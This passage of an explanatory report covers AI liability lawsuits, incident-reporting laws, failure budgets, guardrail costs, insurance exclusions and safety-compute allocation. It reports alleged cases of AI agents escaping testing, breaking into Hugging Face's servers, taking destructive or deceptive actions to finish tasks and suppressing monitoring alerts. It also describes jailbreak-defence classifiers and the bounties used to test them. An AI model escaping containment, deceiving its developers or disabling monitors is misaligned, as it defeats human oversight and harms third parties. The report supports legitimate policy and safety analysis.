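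Other cases involve harm to third parties. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Even if OpenAI is right about this gunman, it could still face the question of how often it should expect people planning violence to ask ChatGPT for help. Florida's attorney general is also suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

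### California and the Hugging Face break-in

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack its agents carried out on Hugging Face in July. The suit alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the public shares. Everything in the complaint is still an allegation.

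According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The complaint, as quoted by Smalley, states that the models "do not behave predictably" and often take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task. California is using this unpredictability as part of its case against the company. If OpenAI knew that its agents might do almost anything to complete a task, it had a reason to contain them even though it couldn't tell what they would try.

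OpenAI could fairly reply that nobody would have guessed the actual sequence of events. KQED points out that the models "were told to hack", though not to break into another company's servers. A court following the reasoning in *Hughes* would probably find the harm foreseeable if it described the harm broadly, as an attack on somebody's computers by hacking agents that had already reached the internet without permission. OpenAI would have a stronger defense if the court described the harm as narrowly as in *Doughty*, as agents misunderstanding a scorer and looking for clues about it at another company.

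OpenAI has responded publicly that California singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. It doesn't help it argue that the problem was unforeseeable, at least if the labs identified it before July.

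Bonta also alleges deception. OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of related profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting each misled user would produce a far larger sum. The court orders could matter more than the penalties because they could affect how OpenAI tests its models.

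### The EU's new directive on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use.

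It also makes defects easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. This would help claimants, who usually can't examine the model themselves.

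A company can still escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Some member states may withhold this defence. It could apply to unpredicted AI failures, but it is narrow. The relevant knowledge is what was available to anyone, including the leading researchers, so a company can't use its own lack of research as an excuse. The relevant period also lasts as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that hosts its own chatbot and keeps updating it can't rely forever on what people knew on the day of release.

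Courts have considered defects that are known in general but undetectable in the individual case. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge applied the 1985 directive to patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. At first, no test could identify an infected bag, but doctors knew that some bags were infected. The judge held that the directive's defence for undiscoverable defects was not available once the risk was known. Germany's highest civil court reached a similar conclusion in 1995 about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of an undetectable crack. A developer that knows its failure rate but can't tell which reply will fail is in much the same position as the blood service. If courts follow these rulings, the defence will protect the developer only against kinds of failure that nobody could have discovered.

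The claimant still has to show a defect. Patients were entitled to expect clean blood because nobody had told them otherwise. Chatbots carry warnings that they make mistakes, so developers will probably argue that no reasonable person expects them never to fail. According to the directive's preamble, though, listing every conceivable side effect doesn't make a defective product safe.

The bank's customers would recover little under these rules, because the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss. They would have to rely on data protection law instead. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on fault-based liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

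### Duties to report

Some newer laws require developers to report serious incidents whether or not anyone sues.

| Law | Deadline for a report | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, models that pose systemic risks | Without undue delay | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
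| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually 15 days, less for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The dates for high-risk systems come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delays their original start date of August 2026. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. A bank's support agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that decides who gets a loan would.

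California's law, SB 53, leaves out most guardrail failures because its critical safety incidents are mainly those that involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, but it could fall under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That category excludes behaviour in a test designed to produce it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applies. Neither of Bonta's two claims depends on the definition of a critical safety incident.

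### Is anybody to blame?

A court can order a company to pay for harm even when nobody is morally to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would create more and more such cases. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough about how it will behave. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. If that behavior does harm, Matthias argued, blaming them would be unjust and the machine can't be blamed either, so nobody is responsible.

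Matthias had in mind machines that keep learning while people use them. The models behind today's chatbots mostly don't change between updates, so a developer can test the same model it releases. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because even a fixed model can do things its developer didn't foresee.

One reply is that a company has full control over whether to release an AI agent and give it access to, say, bank accounts, even when it knows it can't predict what the agent will do. The philosopher Deborah Johnson made a related argument in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), that a responsibility gap isn't inevitable because people decide how to design these systems and who will answer for them. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that people can be responsible in several ways, including by having to explain what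 happened or put it right, and that at least some of these remain even when nobody could have predicted the outcome.

These replies work better against a careless company than a careful one. If the bank has taken every reasonable precaution and still expects one leak a year, nobody has done anything wrong when that leak happens, and blaming an engineer would be unfair. But the same is true of any unavoidable accident with a car or a medicine, and societies deal with those by deciding in advance who pays. That doesn't solve the problem John Danaher called the retribution gap in a 2016 paper. People want to punish someone for a serious harm, and compensation from a company may not satisfy them.

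*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, describes four kinds of responsibility that can be missing, of which blame is only one. Another is "active responsibility", the duty to prevent harm. In the bank's case, a gap in active responsibility may be the more practical worry. The bank could assume that the developer has tested for leaks while the developer assumes that the bank has restricted access, so neither acts until a customer complains.

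### Does measuring failures make a company easier to sue?

A company that publishes a forecast of its failures gives future claimants a document showing what it knew. This has already happened with other kinds of safety research. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, along with a later OpenAI report that more capable models are harder to supervise.

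The best-known precedent is *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), about a Ford Pinto that caught fire after a collision. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The tests hurt Ford's case because the company had sold the car without fixing the problem. A company that measured a risk and then reduced it would be in a much better legal position.

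Withholding information about failures also carries legal risk. California's deception claim depends on the difference between what OpenAI knew and what it told the public, so publishing all 80 incidents would have removed much of the basis for it. A clear warning can also help against a claim like that of Garcia, who alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. A manufacturer can't safely avoid learning about dangers either, because American courts have long held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, which includes what reasonable testing would have revealed.

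It is harder to prove what a company should have known than what it wrote down. Suppose, hypothetically, that a chatbot causes ten harmful failures a year and each leads to a $1 million claim. Claimants win 30% of the time if the company has never measured its failure rate, and 60% if they can quote the company's own forecast of that rate. The company can expect to pay $3 million a year without the forecast and $6 million with it. It saves money only if the forecast helps it prevent more than half of the failures.

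Under strict liability, the claimants' chances would depend much less on what the company knew. If they won 80% of the time regardless of what it knew, the expected cost would be $8 million, and each failure prevented would save $800,000. The company would then gain from measuring its failures as long as the measurement cost less than it saved. This is a good but not decisive argument for strict liability. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, objects that courts can't weigh all the consequences of making companies pay when they aren't at fault, and that the rule could discourage systems whose benefits are large but less visible than the harm.

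Lawmakers could also keep an AI company's published forecasts out of court while leaving its logs, test results and release decisions available to claimants. Federal law in the United States similarly bars people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, so that investigators can write frankly about causes. Courts still admit the facts that the investigators collected. If the AI rule also covered internal tests, it would protect a company that knew about a dangerous failure rate and released the model anyway, as Ford did with the Pinto.

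## How should money and effort be divided among safeguards?

A deployer that knows its failure rate still has to decide how low the rate should be and how much to spend on lowering it. The term "safety budget" can mean either the number of failures a deployer will tolerate, such as ten leaked accounts a year, or the money, computing power and staff time that go into preventing failures. A deployer that tolerates no failures can't release anything, because no known guardrail works every time. The last few failures also usually take the most money and effort to prevent.

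### Where the next dollar should go

The usual rule is to spend each extra dollar where it removes the most expected harm. For one kind of failure,

expected harm = rate × exposure × severity

where the rate is the chance of a failure per conversation, the exposure is the number of conversations, and the severity is the average loss per failure. Suppose the telephone company's assistant has two million conversations a month, with these invented figures:

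| Failure | Rate | Failures a month | Loss per failure | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive reply | 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 | $20 | $20,000 |
| Leak of account details | 1 in 200,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Phone's location given to a stalker | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Abusive replies make up almost 99% of the failures but only 12% of the loss. If each safeguard costs $10,000 a month, a consent check that stops 90% of the location failures saves $90,000, and a limit that stops 80% of the account leaks saves $40,000. A filter that stops half of the abusive replies saves $10,000, which only covers its cost. The company should therefore buy the consent check first and the limit second. It also has to recalculate the savings after each purchase, because failures often have joint causes and one safeguard can reduce the number left for the next to prevent.

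### Why the rule misleads for catastrophes

Suppose a model has a tiny chance of helping someone carry out an attack that does $100 billion of damage. After a year without such an attack, the rule of three lets the developer conclude only that it should expect fewer than three a year. The expected harm is then between zero and $300 billion a year, a range too wide to help decide whether to spend $10 million on a filter. Forecasting methods can narrow the range, but their errors are largest for the rarest failures.

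Expected cost also doesn't show whether a loss would be ruinous. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion loss has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100 million. But a company with $2 billion in assets can't lose more than $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. If it applies the rule only to its own losses, it will value prevention at a fiftieth of its full value.

The opposite mistake is to multiply an unmeasurable probability by an enormous loss and spend the whole budget on that risk. A developer could then neglect self-harm, which certainly happens, to guard against an attack that may never come. It seems more sensible to set aside a separate sum for catastrophes and spend it on measures whose value doesn't depend on knowing the probability, such as restricting access. The developer can also pay people to attack its guardrails and measure how much effort they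 need to get through.

### Two filters with the same blind spots

Suppose a product would have 2,000 failures a month without any filter. A filter that catches 90% of them leaves 200. If a second filter also catches 90%, independently of the first, it leaves 20. But if the two filters miss mostly the same failures, the second might catch only 20% of the remaining 200, which leaves 160.

Suppose a system would produce 2,000 failures a month without safeguards, and a first filter costing $10,000 a month prevents 1,800 of them, at less than $6 each. A second filter at the same price could also catch 90% of the 2,000 when tested alone, but its added benefit depends on how many of the remaining 200 it catches. If its misses are independent of the first filter's, it prevents 180 more failures, at about $56 each. If the two filters tend to miss the same failures, it might prevent only 40 more, at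 $250 each. A deployer should therefore test a new filter on the failures that got past the old one and pay little attention to its overall score.

Filters are likely to overlap when developers train them on the same examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for a way to avoid this. They compared two guard models of different sizes with a probe, using about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The guard models read the text, while the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the main model as it writes.

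All three were trained on the same kind of data, but the probe's scores correlated less with the larger guard model's scores than the smaller guard model's did. The probe alone was slightly worse than the larger guard model, but combining them stopped more attacks than combining the two guard models. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same attacks they used to score it, which inflates the pairs' results, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger guard model. The result suggests that a second filter adds more when it uses different evidence from the first, even if it isn't the best filter available.

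### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

The guard models in that experiment are from the Constitutional Classifiers series, which Anthropic trains on examples generated from a written "constitution" of what is allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. That version also added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate for harmless queries. Its successor adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

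Most of the saving comes from not running an expensive guard model on every exchange. In an intermediate version, a small model read every exchange and passed about 10% to a second model that cost three times as much. If the second model costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. In the final version, the probe reads every exchange instead and passes on only 5.5%. The probe costs almost nothing because it uses numbers the main model has already calculated, so the average cost is about 0.055 units, an eighth of the intermediate version's.

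Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got detailed answers to more than five of the testers' eight target questions.

| Version | Computing cost (first = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both sides | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
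| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in cost is large and convincing, but the gain in security is less certain. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found jailbreaks against the third version that worked across many questions, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

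Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The earlier figure is rough, because *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured it on only 5,000 conversations, or 19 refusals. The table also lists the later team's own implementation of the first design, which refused just 0.073%. The final version's rate is about a third lower than that, and the two versions in between refused even less. Much of the 87% drop therefore probably comes from changes other than the probe.

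Whether a filter can acceptably refuse 0.05% of harmless queries depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose one query in 100,000 seeks help with a weapon and the filter catches 95% of these. Out of a million queries, it stops nine or ten dangerous ones and refuses about 500 harmless ones, or roughly 50 for each dangerous query stopped. That ratio is acceptable if the filter might prevent a mass killing, but few companies would accept it to block rude jokes.

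Testing also costs money, but bug bounties are cheap for a company because it pays for successes and not for hours. In an early bounty, Anthropic offered 183 outsiders up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on every forbidden question. They spent over 3,000 hours on the prototype and found none, although Anthropic reports that a bounty on the first generation did turn one up. The people who attacked the final version spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious jailbreak, which is about $174,000 of labour at an assumed $100 an hour. The people most likely to misuse a jailbreak may prefer to keep it, whatever the reward.

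### Matching the spending to the cause

Which safeguards are worth paying for depends on why the model fails. If its training didn't cover some kind of request, the developer should pay for better training and for tests that check whether it worked. This training can need very little data. Qi and colleagues used only 256 examples to teach Llama-2 to recover from harmful openings. Better training also helps every product that uses the model, so the developer can spread the cost across more products than a single deployer can.

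More training is unlikely to fix a limit of the architecture, such as the single stream of tokens that makes prompt injection possible. Money is better spent on narrow permissions and containment in such cases. One drawback is that a contained system such as CaMeL completes somewhat fewer tasks than an uncontained one.

Context faults, such as a bad system prompt, can appear suddenly and are often easy to undo, so most of the benefit comes from monitoring and fast rollback. The harm is roughly the number of failures per hour multiplied by the hours until somebody stops them. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) found a median detection time of 72 hours in 36 public incidents involving AI and other automated systems. If a fault causes 50 failures an hour and takes 72 hours to detect and another 24 to reverse, it causes 4,800 failures. Halving the detection time would prevent 1,800 of them,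 compared with 600 for halving the rollback time.

Releasing a product in stages limits how many people encounter failures that the company didn't foresee and so couldn't train against. Suppose a new kind of failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, in a product with a million conversations a day. If the company releases the product to everyone and takes three days to notice and fix the fault, about 300 conversations go wrong. If it first releases the product to 1% of users, the failure occurs about once a day. Even if the company then takes ten days to notice the fault and three to fix it, only about 13 conversations go wrong. Staged release is much less effective against rarer failures, because one that occurs once in a million conversations would appear in the 1% trial only about every 100 days. Companies therefore also need to keep staff on call, have a way to switch features off,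 and set aside money for the people harmed.

When the cause of a failure is uncertain, as it often is, it makes sense to begin with measures that work against several causes. For example, an assistant that can't open other customers' records can't leak them, even if it was poorly trained, follows a hidden instruction or has a careless system prompt.

### What insurers will and won't cover

A deployer can also buy insurance against the remaining risk, but insurers can exclude harms involving AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made three optional exclusions for generative AI available. With the broadest, a general liability policy no longer pays when generative AI leads to physical injuries or damaged property, or to what insurers call "personal and advertising injury", such as libel (Insurance Journal, 2026). If the telephone company's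 policy contained this exclusion and the assistant helped a stalker find and hurt someone, the insurer could refuse to pay. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

According to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed by April to adopt the standard exclusions or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. These records don't establish the headline's claim about thousands of policies, because a filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain it. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

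Lam argues that exclusions keep the market stable, since insurers might otherwise refuse to cover a customer at all. Insurers also have reason to be cautious because AI failures can be correlated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay much more than $20 million. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays $1 billion in one year out of 100.

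Other insurers sell separate AI policies. Armilla AI (2026) offers cover of up to $25 million per organisation, including for generative AI and agents. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* describes a package that adds $10 million of cyber cover and specifies in advance which policy pays when a loss involves both a cyber incident and the AI system's behaviour. The customer therefore doesn't have to wait while two insurers argue.

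Rosanes (2026) reported in August, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, that no "admitted" product, meaning one sold under state regulators' normal approval, replaced the excluded cover. Smaller American businesses gained another option in November, when Cowbell announced a policy for those whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026).

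Insurance only reduces harm if safer customers pay less. Fortune (2025) reports that the start-up AIUC audits agents by trying to make them fail, and bases its prices on how safe they are. If the telephone company's premium were 1.5 times its expected loss, a safeguard that cut its expected loss by $40,000 would save it $60,000 in premiums. This discount reduces harm only if the audit predicts failures in real use, and agents often behave differently in tests. With a $25 million limit, the insurer also neither covers nor charges for losses above that amount in a much larger catastrophe.

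### Failure budgets by risk class

Four formal proposals from 2026 are meant to replace this case-by-case judgement. In the simplest, Bajaj's, the number of failures a deployer is allowed depends on how the system is used.

| Class | Example | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions, medical triage | 1 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service chatbot | 5 |
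| Internal productivity | Document search | 20 |
| Experimental | Research prototypes | 100 |

A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The share of the budget used is

(weighted failures per 1,000 requests) / (budget)

In Bajaj's example, a credit system handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical and one high-severity failure. The weighted total is 5, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, which is 5% of the budget. Bajaj's table gives 50% and a warning because of an arithmetic error. Under the formula, the system could have 33 critical failures a month and stay within its budget.

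The weights are hard to defend because they count one critical failure, even a death, as equal to six trivial ones. The outcome also depends heavily on who assigns the severities. The six kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's published forecast test add up to about 6.8 per 1,000 replies, assuming no reply counts twice. They exceed the customer-facing budget of 5 if all are rated medium severity, but use about two-thirds of it if all are rated low.

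Failure rates of this size are easy to measure if somebody checks enough replies. About 3,000 replies without a failure would show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In practice, deployers may count only the failures they notice. Bajaj classes 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning no alarm went off and someone found the problem through an audit, a review or a complaint. Public incidents are a biased sample, but a deployer with no monitoring would always appear to be within the limit. Setting the limit before choosing a model is still a good idea, because it forces lawyers, managers and engineers to agree on what they will accept.

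### A certificate borrowed from aviation

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that the EU's AI Act and other major frameworks demand acceptable risk without saying what number is acceptable. They would have a regulator publicly fix the highest tolerable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions in which it must hold. The developer would then have to show that its system meets the limit. In their example of a car's automatic braking, δ is one failure in a billion hours, a standard borrowed from aircraft. They split it among failure modes:

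total risk ≈ Σ (exposure to a condition × failure probability in that condition) ≤ δ

Their three conditions are sensor noise, glare and a scratched lens. With invented numbers, the split might look like this:

| Condition | Share of driving time | Failures allowed per billion hours in that condition | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Glare | 10% | 3 | 0.3 |
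| Scratched lens | 1% | 30 | 0.3 |

A rare condition can be allowed a higher failure rate because it adds fewer failures to the total. A chatbot deployer could similarly divide the failures it tolerates among hidden instructions, long conversations and faulty updates if it knew how often each occurred.

Levy and Perl estimate the failure probability with a tool called RoMA, which makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA can calculate how often they would cross a danger threshold, even if none did in the test. For language models, this assumption often fails when the alterations are random typing errors. In one such test, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true value, but an error of that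 size is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion.

Sampling is another obstacle. Levy and Perl bound the error of the average with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

samples for a margin of error t and confidence 1 − α. For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million samples a second, that would take about 73,000 years. Counting failures directly would be far quicker, since 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure would be enough, but nobody could run that many realistic trials of an agent whose tasks take hours.

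The certificate also covers only random accidents, not attacks or conditions outside the agreed range, which cause many of the guardrail failures that matter most. Levy and Perl's braking example illustrates the procedure but doesn't test a deployed system. Their proposal to make a regulator state the acceptable failure rate is still useful because it separates a political choice from an engineering measurement. For chatbots, the regulator would have to set a far looser limit than aviation's for anyone to be able to check whether a system meets it.

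### Budgets that change while the system runs

A certificate can be out of date after the next update. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a monitoring system of the same name that would instead estimate risk continually and intervene when it gets too high. They define risk as expected harm (the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its loss) and divide it approximately among an AI system's data, hardware and model, each of which has a budget.

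Suppose three components have budgets of 3, 1 and 6 units of harm, and their current risks are 4, 1 and 4. The total risk of 9 is within the overall budget of 10, but the first component, the data, has a risk of 4 against a budget of 3. CENTRY might therefore restrict some of the data. To do this, it predicts how the AI system will behave, measures how far the real behaviour differs from the prediction, and updates its estimate of which component is responsible. It aims to keep every component within budget over some future period with at least a chosen probability.

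Nobody observes the component risks directly, so CENTRY has to estimate them from behaviour. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not identify the source. Their guarantees hold only if the estimates are well calibrated and the available interventions work. Calibration would need records of past failures with known causes, but companies seldom publish such records and often can't establish the causes.

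The basic version also leaves out deployment context, which is a serious gap for guardrails, though Banerjee and Raju say that others could add it. When xAI's old instructions made Grok praise Hitler, a monitor using this version could have attributed the failure only to the data, the hardware or the model. Continual monitoring suits changing products better than a single test does, but the proposal is mainly a way to organise failure data, which would still be needed.

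### How much computing power should go to safety?

The fourth proposal concerns how a leading AI developer divides its computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that is 18 months away from AI better than the top human experts. The lab initially uses 50% of its computing power to make its AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. The risk Gan considers is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

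Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which multiplies the danger at every later moment by e^(−S). With a 5% share, S grows by about 0.086 a month, so the danger halves roughly every eight months compared with what it would otherwise have been. Learning speed depends on the safety share as follows:

speed = ½ + ½ × √(share / 5%)

Doubling the dedicated share of computing power to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Half of the learning happens without dedicated computing power, for example by studying models already in use, and the other half has diminishing returns as computing power increases.

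A safety discovery reduces only the danger that comes after it, so earlier discoveries prevent more harm. If the danger were the same every month, a discovery that halved it would prevent half of the total harm if made on the first day but only a quarter if made at the midpoint. Customers also lose less from early cuts in service, when models are weaker and there is less computing power to give up. Gan therefore finds that safety should get more of its computing power early. A plan of this kind lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, with customers giving up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases the total danger, H, falls by about half, since the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

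Gan also asks whether the extra computing power should come from customers or from research on more capable models. In the baseline, it should come from customers, because they gain so much once that research is finished that they would lose more from delaying it than from giving up the computing power. If research uses more than about 64% of the computing power, the extra should come from research instead. Gan reports that at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in its 2026 accounts went to uses other than paying customers, which favours taking it from research. In one week of 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing.

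Nobody can measure the failure rate used in this model. The 75% figure is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the speed of safety learning to match a further judgement, that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40%. The results therefore aren't evidence of how much safety research achieves, and Gan calls them a scenario.

The case for spending early doesn't depend on the exact starting risk, but it does depend on how long safety knowledge stays useful and how long the danger lasts. The baseline assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date and that the danger ends after 18 months. If lessons from today's models don't apply to later ones, early spending will provide less protection, and a developer would do better to keep more of its budget for the models that are dangerous.
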